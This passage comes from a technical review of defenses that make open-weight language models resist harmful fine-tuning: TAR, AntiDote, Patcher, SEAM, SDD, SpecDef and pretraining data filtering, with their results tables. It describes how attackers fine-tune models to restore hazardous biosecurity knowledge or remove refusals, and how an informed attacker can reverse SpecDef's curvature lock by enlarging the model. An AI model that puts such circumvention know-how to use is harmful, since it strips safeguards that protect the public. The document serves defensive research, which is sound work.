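Tamirisa and colleagues found two problems with using the negative of the attacker's loss as the tamper-resistance loss, as MLAC does. First, cross-entropy has no upper limit, so maximizing it can make training diverge, much as Huang and colleagues found when developing Booster. Second, even with a cap on the loss, the defense only hindered the first few steps of the simulated attack. The attacker's loss started high, then quickly fell and stayed low.

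TAR worked better with entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.001 and one wrong token 0.997 has a cross-entropy of 6.9 but an entropy of only about 0.02. If it gives all four tokens a probability of 0.25, both measures are 1.39. Maximizing entropy instead of cross-entropy therefore favors the even spread over the confident mistake.

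Llama-3 has 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, so the entropy of its next-token predictions can't exceed log(128,256), or about 11.76. At that maximum, the attacker's loss is also 11.76 on every token. Tamirisa and colleagues aim to keep the attacker's loss flat at a high value rather than just raise its starting point. Maximizing cross-entropy directly probably raises the loss but leaves a gradient that the attacker can follow to lower it again. When they maximized entropy instead, the loss eventually stayed high through all 64 steps of the simulated attack.

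The effect lasted beyond the simulated attack. In a biosecurity attack of 1,000 steps, the model's entropy stayed close to its maximum for about 200 steps, and the attacker's loss never fell below 7. When the same attack was run on a model protected by LLMU, an earlier unlearning method, it took fewer than 20 steps to bring the loss down to the level at which hazardous knowledge returns.

### Resistance to recovering hazardous knowledge

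The main experiments applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 750 outer-loop steps in each of three domains. The test attacks, 26 for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other two domains, ran for 500 steps by default. They differed in data, optimizer, learning rate, batch size and other settings, and each ran three times with different random seeds. As before, retain accuracy is measured on MMLU and forget accuracy on WMDP.

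One way to compare safeguards is by the share of suppressed accuracy that the attacks recover:

(forget accuracy after attack − before attack) / (undefended accuracy − before attack)

For TAR in biosecurity, this is (35.2 − 28.1) / (70.5 − 28.1), or about 17%. For RMU, an unlearning method released with WMDP, it is (64.9 − 31.2) / (70.5 − 31.2), or about 86%.

| Domain | Model | Retain accuracy before attack | Forget accuracy, before → after attack | Share recovered |
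|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Undefended | 67.3% | 70.5% | – |
| Biosecurity | RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 86% |
| Biosecurity | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 17% |
| Chemical security | Undefended | 68.2% | 47.8% | – |
| Chemical security | RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 91% |
| Chemical security | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 0% |
| Cybersecurity | Undefended | 68.2% | 46.4% | – |
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 75% |
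| Cybersecurity | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% → 28.6% | 22% |

These large gains in resistance came with a large loss of capability. Retain accuracy fell by 12.6 points in the biosecurity experiment and by 10.6 points on average across the three domains. Since guessing yields 25%, the biosecurity model lost about 30% of its above-chance accuracy on subjects the defender wanted to keep.

Random mapping caused more than half of this drop in retain accuracy, reducing it from 67.3% to 59.7%. With random mapping alone, attacks raised forget accuracy from 27.3% to 61.6%. Training against simulated attacks reduced retain accuracy by another 5 points and provided nearly all of the resistance. Without random mapping, retain accuracy was 62.5% and forget accuracy after attack was 35.5%, almost as low as with the full method. But forget accuracy before any attack was 47.3%, because the tamper-resistance loss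 only applies to attacked copies.

Developers can partly control the trade-off by adjusting λ_TR, the weight on the tamper-resistance loss. With λ_TR at 1, the biosecurity model had a retain accuracy of 62.5% and a post-attack forget accuracy of 39.9%. Raising λ_TR to 4 lowered post-attack forget accuracy by 4.7 points and retain accuracy by 7.8 points.

The defended models could still learn an unrelated subject. Two passes over economics texts raised the biosecurity model's accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its forget accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. However, when TAR kept forget accuracy low during an attack, the attacked model also did poorly on everything else. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this the attacker's problem, but acknowledge that legitimate users could also damage the model if their data happens to include restricted material, as a developer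 adapting it for biology research might.

### What the simulated attacks cost

Simulating separate attacks of many lengths would take far too much compute for a model with billions of weights. TAR instead uses one run in place of many, because the weights partway through a 64-step attack are also the result of a shorter attack. If the defender measures the loss every four steps, one run provides attacks of 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 64 steps. Running these 16 attacks separately would take 544 steps instead of 64. The drawback is that the 16 results are not independent, since they all come from the same run.

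Even with the shortcut, 750 outer-loop steps require 48,000 steps of simulated attack. That is 96 times as many as a 500-step test attack, and it excludes the computation for the tamper-resistance and retain losses. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each but don't report the running time. To save memory, they split the weights, gradients and optimizer data across the GPUs and moved the outer loop's optimizer to the CPU during each simulated attack.

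Training against longer simulated attacks gives more protection. Tamirisa and colleagues compared simulated attacks (inner loops) of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and each increase kept the attacker's loss high for longer in a 1,000-step test. The added resistance takes more compute, since the compute needed for the simulated attacks grows in proportion to their length. The researchers list scaling to larger models as an open problem.

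### Dependence on the attacks in training

TAR was less reliable against LoRA and against some learning rates outside its training range. The attacks simulated in training all updated every weight, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ or 4 × 10⁻⁵. An attacker has a reason to try LoRA anyway, because it takes less memory than full fine-tuning.

The average over all attacks can hide such weaknesses. Only two of the 26 biosecurity attacks used LoRA. If 24 attacks had left forget accuracy at 32% and two had restored it fully to about 70%, the average would still have been 35%. An attacker needs only one successful attack and can keep trying.

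Most of the attacks also used data similar to the training data. Twenty of the 26 used biology text from the same source as some of the simulated attacks, and two used only the harmless retain data. Only two used hazardous text from a source not used in training.

An earlier version of TAR shows how much the choice of simulated attacks matters. Its training did not include attacks that combine a phase of harmless text with a phase of hazardous text. These attacks brought forget accuracy to 58.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks was 44.9%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version to the training, the figures dropped to 29.7% and 35.2%. They take this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them, but a patch would not fix copies that people have already downloaded.

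TAR's resistance can depend on the order of the attacker's data. After outside researchers reported this, Tamirisa and colleagues found that a bug in their data-loading software had reused the same orders in training and testing. In a corrected test with five different orders, the attacker's loss stayed high for the first 500 steps each time but varied much more between steps 500 and 1,000.

### Weaker results for refusals

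For refusals, TAR uses the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers. It doesn't maximize entropy here, because a model that refuses has to produce coherent text. The simulated attacker trains a copy of the model on harmful answers, and the defender updates the original weights so that the attacked copy still prefers to refuse. Tamirisa and colleagues note that this doesn't necessarily keep the attacker's loss flat.

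Llama-3-8B-Instruct went through 100 outer-loop steps of TAR, then 100 steps of ordinary fine-tuning to restore some of the lost capability. Each of five test attacks then fine-tuned the model for ten passes over 541 harmful conversations. HarmBench's jailbreak prompts measured the attack success rate before and after the test attacks. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations out of ten, measured capability before the attacks.

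| Model | MT-Bench score | Attack success, before → after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original refusal training | 8.1 | 14.7% → 72.5% |
| Representation rerouting | 8.0 | 1.4% → 84.8% |
| RepNoise (on Llama-2-7B) | 6.2 | 18.8% → 74.5% |
| TAR | 6.3 | 31.4% → 63.9% |

TAR had the lowest attack success rate after fine-tuning, but the rate was only 8.6 points lower than the original model's, and most jailbreak prompts still worked. TAR also failed the stability condition because it lowered the model's MT-Bench score by 1.8 points and, before any tampering, more than doubled the success rate of jailbreak prompts. Tamirisa and colleagues suggest combining TAR with a strong initial safeguard such as rerouting, which resisted the prompts well until fine-tuning began.

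### AntiDote: a network that generates attacks

Most of TAR's extra compute goes into running the simulated attacks. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2025) replaces them with a hypernetwork, a neural network that produces weights for another network. For each harmful prompt, the hypernetwork takes the language model's activations as input and generates a set of LoRA matrices intended to make that model answer harmfully.

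The hypernetwork and the defended model take turns training. In the attacker's turn, the model stays fixed while the hypernetwork learns to generate more damaging matrices. In the defender's turn, the hypernetwork stays fixed while the model learns to prefer safe answers even with those matrices attached. The defender's safety loss is

−log σ(log-probability of the safe answer − log-probability of the harmful answer)

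where σ is the sigmoid function. If the attacked model favors the harmful answer by 2 in log-probability, the loss is about 2.13. If it favors the safe answer by 2, the loss falls to 0.13.

AntiDote computes a separate loss for capability, with the malicious matrices removed. This loss combines next-token prediction on ordinary instructions with a penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities. Sanyal and colleagues argue that removing the matrices keeps the attack from distorting the gradients that preserve capability.

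They claim that the hypernetwork generates an attack orders of magnitude faster than a single step of fine-tuning. The defender also saves memory by training only LoRA modules rather than the full model. However, the defender still has to train the hypernetwork, and each safety update requires running the language model twice, once to get its activations and again with the malicious matrices attached.

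The hypernetwork also removes the need for TAR's gradient approximation, because the defender can compute exact gradients through it. But those gradients are for a substitute attack, in which the hypernetwork produces only low-rank changes in response to one prompt at a time. A real attacker can change every weight over hundreds of steps.

Sanyal and colleagues tested AntiDote on ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. They report harmful scores up to 78% lower than with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, robustness up to 27.4% better than earlier defenses, and capability losses below 0.5% on tests including MMLU and GSM8K. If these results hold up, AntiDote reduces capability far less than TAR does. But the robustness figures are best cases, and the 52 attacks used to measure robustness include jailbreak prompts, which don't change the weights. BeaverTails supplied both training data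 and test questions, so part of the evaluation was in-domain.

### Patcher: reusing a long attack

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) keeps the real simulated attacks but runs fewer of them. Its method, Patcher, fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data and records the attack vector δ, the total change in the weights. It then makes several defense updates with the same vector, each reducing

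α · (safe-answer loss at θ + δ) + (1 − α) · (safe-answer loss at θ)

The first term trains the model to give safe answers after the attack, and the second preserves the safe answers it gives before the attack. TAR needs a new 64-step attack for every defense update. If Patcher used one 64-step attack for 16 updates, it would average four attack steps per update. A parallel version runs the attack and defense at the same time, with the defense using a slightly outdated vector.

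The argument for reuse rests on a bound on the relative error in the defender's gradient, compared with the exact gradient for the attack that the model will actually face:

error ≤ η · [A · T_test + B · (T_test − T_train)] + smaller terms

T_test is the number of steps in the real attack, T_train is the number in the simulated one, and η is the learning rate. A and B depend on how sharply the losses curve and on the relative size of their gradients. The first term comes from treating the attack vector as a constant, and it grows with the length of the real attack, however long the simulated attack is. The second term shrinks as the simulated attack gets longer and disappears when the two lengths match. Reusing the vector for k updates adds an error proportional to η²k, which is small if the learning rate is low and k is not too large.

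The proof assumes that the attacker and defender use the same data and learning rate. It also bounds the gradient error, not the harm the attacked model can do, so the method still needs testing against real attacks. The main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B and full fine-tuning on three harmful datasets. The table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Defense | Attacked with BeaverTails | Attacked with PKU-SafeRLHF | Attacked with Toxic-DPO |
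|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| Patcher | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

Patcher had the lowest attack success rate in every column, and the paper reports that the model remained useful for harmless fine-tuning. TAR did worse than supervised fine-tuning alone, perhaps because its settings did not suit such a small model. Patcher's advantage depended heavily on the attack data. Patcher cut the success rate by about two thirds when the attacker used BeaverTails, but only from 76.1% to 71.4% with Toxic-DPO. On HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests, the Toxic-DPO attack succeeded 57.3% of the time against Patcher and 67.9% against the next-best defense.

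## Making harmful fine-tuning slow or self-defeating

When TAR kept hazardous knowledge suppressed during an attack, the attacked model also became bad at everything else. Tamirisa and colleagues treated this as a side effect, but other researchers deliberately train models so that harmful fine-tuning ruins their general abilities and leaves the attacker with nothing useful. Related methods are designed to make fine-tuning too slow or unstable to be worth running. Both approaches are meant for open-weight models.

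### Coupling harmful and benign gradients

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) argues that earlier self-destructing models such as MLAC's remained vulnerable to high learning rates and large harmful datasets because nothing linked the harmful task to the benign one. The paper's method, SEAM, links the two tasks through their gradients.

SEAM trains the model until its harmful and benign gradients point in roughly opposite directions. The harmful gradient comes from harmful questions with harmful answers, and the benign gradient comes from ordinary instructions and answers. When an attacker then moves the weights against the harmful gradient to lower the harmful loss, the benign loss rises.

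With a small learning rate η, the attacker's step changes the weights by −η · g_a, which changes the benign loss by about −η · (g_a · g_b). Suppose a model has two weights, its benign gradient g_b is (1, 2), and η is 0.1.

| Harmful gradient | Attacker's step | Change in harmful loss | Change in benign loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), same direction | (−0.1, −0.2) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (2, −1), right angle | (−0.2, 0.1) | −0.5 | 0 |
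| (−1, −2), opposite direction | (0.1, 0.2) | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The attacker makes the same progress in all three cases, but in the last one the model gets worse at ordinary tasks by the same amount. When the gradients are opposed, a step of benign fine-tuning also raises the harmful loss, so legitimate users probably won't weaken the model's safety by accident.

SEAM minimizes

unlearning loss + α · refusal loss + β · cos(g_a, g_b)

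with α = 1 and β = 0.01. The cosine is −1 when the gradients are exactly opposed. The refusal loss trains the model on refusals that GPT-4o wrote for the harmful questions. The unlearning loss makes harmful answers less likely, using the same layer-by-layer method as RepNoise. It forces the attacker to take more steps, so that more damage accumulates.

Wang and colleagues removed each term in turn. Without the cosine term, attacks left the model's general ability largely intact. Removing the unlearning loss also reduced the damage from attacks. When they removed the refusal loss, the model performed close to chance even before any attack.

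The exact gradient of the cosine involves second derivatives. SEAM estimates them by computing each gradient twice, once at the current weights and once at weights a distance ε away. In one dimension, if the gradient is 4.000 at one point and 4.003 at a point 0.001 away, the second derivative is about 3. The estimate gets more accurate as ε shrinks, until rounding errors outweigh the gain. An ε of 0.001 worked, while 0.000001 and 0.01 either reduced the model's usefulness or weakened the trap.

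Each training step needs six gradients, compared with two without the cosine, and training took 3.1 times as long. That slowdown was within the range of the earlier defenses that Wang and colleagues timed. The full run was 500 steps with batches of eight on H100 GPUs, using 4,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails and 4,000 ordinary ones from Alpaca.

### SEAM under attack

Before any attack, SEAM lowered Llama-2-7B's average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%. The main attacks used 1,000 harmful examples and 250 steps at five learning rates. The table gives results for a harder version, in which the defender trained on seven of BeaverTails' 14 categories of harm and the attacker used the other seven. In the table, ability means average accuracy on the same four tests.

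| Attacker's learning rate | Undefended: harmful score | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmful score | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 5.0 | 51.6% | 3.8 | 50.9% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 27.1 | 51.9% | 11.7 | 49.7% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 78.5 | 50.2% | 1.5 | 47.7% |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 79.2 | 49.1% | 0.0 | 37.3% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 79.6 | 48.8% | 0.0 | 33.7% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 77.5 | 48.9% | 0.0 | 26.6% |

At the highest learning rate, the SEAM model performed close to chance, while the undefended model kept nearly all of its ability. Wang and colleagues describe this as a dilemma for the attacker, because a weak attack doesn't restore harmful behavior and a strong one destroys the model.

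The weakest attack in the table is an exception because it narrowly compromised the model. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmful score exceeds 10% while its ability stays above 30%, and this attack left the harmful score at 11.7% and ability at 49.7%. In their other tests, where the defender's data covered the attacker's categories, no attack compromised the model. Those tests varied the number of examples and the optimizer, and included LoRA.

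Collapse also explains only part of the protection, because SEAM behaves much like an ordinary resistance method against moderate attacks. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the harmful score was 1.5 and the model had lost little ability. When 20% of an otherwise benign dataset was harmful, the SEAM model had a harmful score of 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the undefended model, and kept an ability of 50.8%.

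Wang and colleagues report similar results for four Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, but did not test very large ones. All of the harmful data came from BeaverTails, which matters because RepNoise failed mainly when the source and format of the attack data changed. The coupling applies to the gradients near the released weights, and the loss does not guarantee that they stay opposed after a long attack. SEAM held against attackers who added a benign training objective or added random noise to the gradients, but Wang and colleagues leave open whether it would hold against attacks designed to pursue one harmful task while preserving the model's abilities.

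### Good answers to the wrong questions

*SDD* (self-degraded defense; Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) aims for a similar collapse using only ordinary supervised training. It pairs harmful requests with well-written answers to unrelated questions. For example, a request for help with cyberbullying a child is paired with a biography of J.K. Rowling. The training set has 8,000 such pairs, covering 14 categories of harm. A program compares each request with its answer and draws a new answer if the two are too closely related.

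SDD trains the model on these answers with the standard next-token loss. Harmful fine-tuning makes the attacker's answers more likely and the model's original responses less likely. Those original responses are refusals in an ordinary safety-trained model but fluent, informative text in an SDD model, so Chen and colleagues expect the attack to damage the SDD model's ability to write good answers to anything.

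This argument has a gap, because a model could become less likely to give the Rowling biography to a would-be bully without becoming less likely to give it to someone who asks about Rowling. Chen and colleagues support the argument with a theorem about a simplified model that classifies inputs using both reliable and misleading features. The theorem shows that harmful fine-tuning can reduce general accuracy under certain conditions, but not that SDD training creates those conditions.

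The experiments show a collapse. The attacks used AdvBench, and the benign fine-tuning used ShareGPT, a set of chatbot conversations. OpenBookQA is a test of elementary science.

| Model | Llama-2-7B: MMLU | Llama-2-7B: OpenBookQA | Llama-2-7B-Chat: MMLU | Llama-2-7B-Chat: OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.9% | 31.4% | 46.4% | 33.4% |
| SDD | 45.8% | 31.8% | 47.0% | 33.0% |
| SDD after benign fine-tuning | 45.9% | 32.6% | 49.1% | 35.0% |
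| SDD after harmful fine-tuning | 25.8% | 13.4% | 29.3% | 13.8% |

This comparison doesn't include an undefended model that went through the same harmful fine-tuning, so it can't show how much of the damage SDD caused. In the SEAM experiments, however, harmful fine-tuning barely reduced the undefended model's ability.

Chen and colleagues tested SDD against attacks of 10, 50 and 100 examples. After 100 examples, the harmfulness rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat was 80.0% without a defense and 0% with SDD. For the base Llama-2-7B, it was 43.3% without a defense and 18.1% with SDD. Chen and colleagues caution that the rate counts only answers given the worst grade, so a rate of 0% does not mean all the answers were harmless. Before any attack, the SDD chat model's average harmfulness grade was 2.14 out of 5, compared with 1.06 for the original, probably because the grader gave refusals better grades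 than irrelevant answers. A variant of SDD that puts a fixed refusal before the irrelevant answer resisted attacks about as well.

SDD should take less compute than SEAM because it needs one gradient per step and no simulated attack, though the main text doesn't report a running time. The defender needs harmful requests but no harmful answers.

Wang and colleagues mention two similar methods, CTRAP and Token Buncher. CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model to produce a fixed token afterwards. Token Buncher defends against harmful reinforcement learning, an attack the main SEAM and SDD experiments did not include.

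### Singular values and the size of a stable step

Slowing an attacker down requires controlling how fast training converges, which depends on the curvature of the loss. Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. If it is high in any direction, large steps overshoot in that direction and the loss increases.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the loss has curvature 10 in one direction and 1 in the other. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining distance to the minimum in each direction by 1 − η × curvature, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, the steep direction reaches its minimum in one step, and the distance in the flat direction halves about every seven steps. If the steep curvature rises to 10,000, the same learning rate multiplies the distance in that direction by −999, and training diverges. Reducing η to 0.0001 makes training stable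 again, but halving the distance in the flat direction then takes about 6,900 steps.

A defender can raise the curvature by increasing the singular values of the weight matrices, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches its input in different directions. If a matrix in the middle of the network has large singular values, a small change in an earlier layer has a large effect on the output.

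The defender also has to keep the model's answers the same. In a model whose output is a · b · x, where a and b are weights and x is the input, multiplying a by 1,000 and dividing b by 1,000 leaves every output unchanged. But the curvature in the direction of b is proportional to a², so it becomes a million times higher.

Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues used this relationship to build a training lock in *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*. The lock makes convergence on any later task too slow and unstable. They compare it to digital rights management, the technical locks that publishers put on films and software, and to the laws against circumventing those locks. Such laws can give a lock legal force even if a skilled person could break it.

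### The guarantee and its assumptions

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) develops the theory further and tests a version called SpecDef. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a factor α and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output.

The guarantee is that SpecDef can push the highest curvature of the loss above any value the defender chooses, while leaving the model's outputs unchanged. It follows from a lower bound:

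highest curvature ≥ σ(A) · σ₁(W) · σ(C) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂

Here σ₁(W) is the largest singular value of the altered weight matrix. A and C stand for the parts of the calculation before and after this matrix, and σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of those parts. The two cosines measure how well the matrices line up. If a cosine is zero, the bound gives no guarantee, so the defender may have to alter more layers or more singular values.

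The effect on the number of training steps depends on further assumptions. For a smooth, convex loss and the best possible method that uses only gradients, the number of steps grows with the square root of the curvature, so a 10,000-fold increase in curvature would require about 100 times as many steps. For smooth, non-convex losses, the bound for gradient descent grows with the square of the curvature. These are worst-case results over all losses of a given curvature, so a particular attack can converge faster.

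In practice, SpecDef also relies on a lower limit on useful learning rates. Many language models learn nothing at rates below about 10⁻⁶, because the updates become numerically ineffective. If α is large enough, every learning rate high enough to change the model makes training diverge.

### SpecDef in experiments

Rosati and colleagues altered the 25 largest singular values in five randomly chosen layers of Llama-3.1-8B. One attack was meant to restore biosecurity knowledge to a model that had undergone ELM, an unlearning method. The other was harmful fine-tuning on BeaverTails. An attack ended when it reached a score of 60% or when the model diverged, defined as a doubling of its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text). The table gives averages over three runs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

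| α | Biosecurity: steps, final accuracy | Runs that diverged | Harmful fine-tuning: steps, final score | Runs that diverged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 120, 62% | None | 293, 62% | None |
| 1,000 | 176, 42% | Some | 33, 67% | Some |
| 10,000 | 13, 20% | All | 13, 62% | Some |
| 1 million | 10, 22% | All | 10, 4% | All |

SpecDef works well only when α is high enough, and how high depends on the attack. With α at 1,000, harmful fine-tuning reached its target in about a ninth of the usual number of steps. Rosati and colleagues expected this, because larger gradients speed up training until it becomes unstable. A developer who sets α too low could therefore make the attack easier.

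With α at 1 million, both attacks diverged in every run at all five learning rates tested. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, LoRA attacks failed in every run with α at 10,000. Three optimizers that adjust to curvature also diverged in every run once α reached a high enough value, which was at most 100,000 for each optimizer.

SpecDef requires no harmful examples and no training. Processing ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B took less than 15 seconds. Scores on MMLU and three other benchmarks changed by at most one point, even with α at 1 billion. But the inserted layers make the model larger, and altering every layer of a 360-million-parameter model increased it to 876 million parameters.

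### The limit for an informed attacker

Rosati and colleagues also proved that an attacker who understands the defense can restore fast convergence. They first considered other ways a defender could slow training. The defender could put the model in a poor local minimum, but such minima are rare in deep networks, hard to find and possible to escape. The defender could also move the weights farther from those the attacker wants, but a pretrained model is already close to good weights for most tasks. The remaining option is to raise curvature. If the inputs are bounded and the activation functions are well behaved, only changes to the weight matrices can raise it without limit.

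The attacker can reverse such changes by accepting a larger model. Making the model about k times larger is enough to reduce its largest singular value from M to the k-th root of M. If M is 1 million, k = 6 reduces it to 10. If the defender raises M to 1 billion, the attacker can still reduce it to 10 with k = 9, which requires a model only about 50% larger than k = 6 does.

Tests on SmolLM2-360M, with every layer altered, showed the same pattern. The attacker needed about four times as many parameters with α at 100,000, six times with α at 1 million and ten times with α at 10 million. In the last case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 GB and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. A consumer graphics card can handle that, but a tenfold increase in parameters would be a much bigger obstacle with a 20-billion-parameter model.

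Rosati and colleagues conclude that controlling convergence can deter attackers with little skill or compute, but can't protect against well-resourced ones such as states. This conclusion applies to any defense that works by slowing convergence. They also doubt that simply flattening the loss would help, because a flat loss allows larger steps, although they think a more selective reduction in curvature might. Their doubt about flattening raises a concern about Booster, which relies on it.

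SEAM and SDD are designed to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model rather than to slow the training, so the proof does not clearly rule them out. But neither has a comparable guarantee. The SEAM theorem limits the error in the defender's gradient estimate, not what an attacker can achieve.

### Whether legitimate fine-tuning still works

SpecDef fails the trainability condition because it blocks fine-tuning on all data, including harmless data. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future versions might restrict the effect to particular kinds of data. They see the method's main use as preventing accidental damage to safety training, but for now it does so by preventing people from adapting the model at all. That may suit a developer who wants people to run a model without changing it. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto,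 Ablin and colleagues argue that concerns about unauthorized uses may sometimes outweigh the benefits of letting users modify the weights.

SEAM did much better. After fine-tuning on SST2, the SEAM model reached 94.4% accuracy and the original reached 94.0%. On GSM8K, the SEAM model reached 17.3% and the original 18.8%. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on 2,000 harmless requests that sound dangerous. The SEAM model kept its general ability and still refused 98% of unsafe requests in XSTest, while the original refused 90%. But the answers in the fine-tuning data were also harmless, so training a content filter on real harmful text might still trigger the collapse.

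### Collapse and repeated attempts

A collapsed model is useless to the attacker, who still has the original download. Wang and colleagues found that a destroyed SEAM model was extremely hard to restore, but this matters little if the attacker can make another copy and try different settings. Each failed attempt loses only the compute for that run, which was 250 steps in the main SEAM attack. SpecDef models often diverged after about ten steps.

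The collapse is therefore safe only if it happens under every attack the attacker is able to run. The model also needs to be tested during each run, because it could become harmful before it loses its abilities. The main SEAM and SDD results come from models tested after the attack had finished. For a careless user, though, a visible collapse is better than a model that has become unsafe without any obvious sign.

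An attacker can also avoid triggering a self-destructive safeguard by not training the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested attacks that leave the weights unchanged on a Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct model with such a safeguard. The model gave harmful responses substantially more often when the attack combined malicious system prompts with prefilled answers, and also when it interfered with the model's internal representation of refusal.

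## Filtering hazardous knowledge out of pretraining data

The defenses covered so far all modify a model that has finished pretraining, so an attacker can try to recover what it learned. Rosati and colleagues tested this attack against several well-known unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Some slowed the attack at low learning rates, but none stopped it once the attacker had tried enough rates.

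A developer can instead remove hazardous text before pretraining, so that an attacker has to teach the model the subject rather than recover knowledge it already has. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this against an attacker who has the weights and a large collection of hazardous biology papers and can fine-tune for 10,000 steps, 20 times as many as in TAR's standard test.

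### The filtering pipeline

O'Brien and colleagues filtered for the kind of biology knowledge that WMDP measures. The WMDP benchmark comes with 24,453 papers on hazardous subjects and 66,360 on general biology, which they used as labeled examples. The pipeline has three stages:

1. **Build a blocklist.** Llama 3.3 70B extracted specialist terms from 15,231 of the hazardous papers, then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk. O'Brien and colleagues kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in hazardous papers. The final list had 6,178 terms.
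2. **Search every document for the terms.** A document with fewer than two of them stays in the training data. About 92% of documents pass at this stage, which needs only ordinary processors.
3. **Classify the remaining documents.** ModernBERT-Large, a small text classifier fine-tuned on 198,184 labeled documents, scores each one in chunks. The pipeline removes the document if any chunk scores above a threshold.

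The strong filter removes every document the blocklist flags, without consulting the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in annealing, a shorter final phase with more scientific and instructional text. The weak filter also uses the blocklist alone in the main phase, but adds the classifier in annealing, where it removed 4.96% of documents. On a test set that included web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

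Building and running the full pipeline on both phases took 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training one model, but its share of GPU time was higher. The filtering run used 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 GPU-hours, compared with 15,600 for training one model. However, a developer can reuse the filtered data for later models.

### Knowledge and general ability before an attack

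O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They repeated a little of the filtered models' training data to make up for the removed text.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues used two harder versions to measure what the models knew. The robust version leaves out 405 questions that three other language models answered correctly from the answer choices alone. In the cloze version, the model never sees the choices together, and the one it gives the highest probability counts as its answer. Guessing yields 25% on both.

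| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, robust | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the cloze questions. On the robust questions, they lost only 42–50% of the unfiltered model's above-chance accuracy, perhaps because test-taking tricks still work on some of them. The largest drop on a general test was 1.7 points on MMLU, far less than TAR's average loss of 10.6 points.

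Anthropic ran a similar experiment at about the same time. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their chosen filter reduced WMDP accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of the model's above-chance accuracy, with no significant drop in performance on prose, code or MMLU. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified synthetic test documents most accurately, but adding it as a second check on real data produced a model with slightly more hazardous knowledge than one trained without filtering. Chen and colleagues left resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

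### Resistance to fine-tuning

The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* made two passes over the WMDP hazardous papers, about 305 million tokens. Two of the four runs updated every weight, and the other two used LoRA. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model with representation rerouting, both with and without latent adversarial training. Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's activations to provoke harmful answers and trains the model to resist. They left out TAR because it needed a lot of compute and was hard to train reliably.

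Before the attacks, rerouting and filtering suppressed hazardous knowledge about equally well, but the filtered models resisted fine-tuning more than ten times as long as the rerouted ones. O'Brien and colleagues report substantial resistance through the full 10,000 steps, though they plot accuracy after the attacks without listing the final scores. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid rerouting but did not change the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, as one would expect if those models had little hidden knowledge to uncover.

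The WMDP papers supplied the blocklist, the attacker's training data and some of the test questions. This helped the defender because the filter closely matched the test, but it also gave the attacker unusually relevant data.

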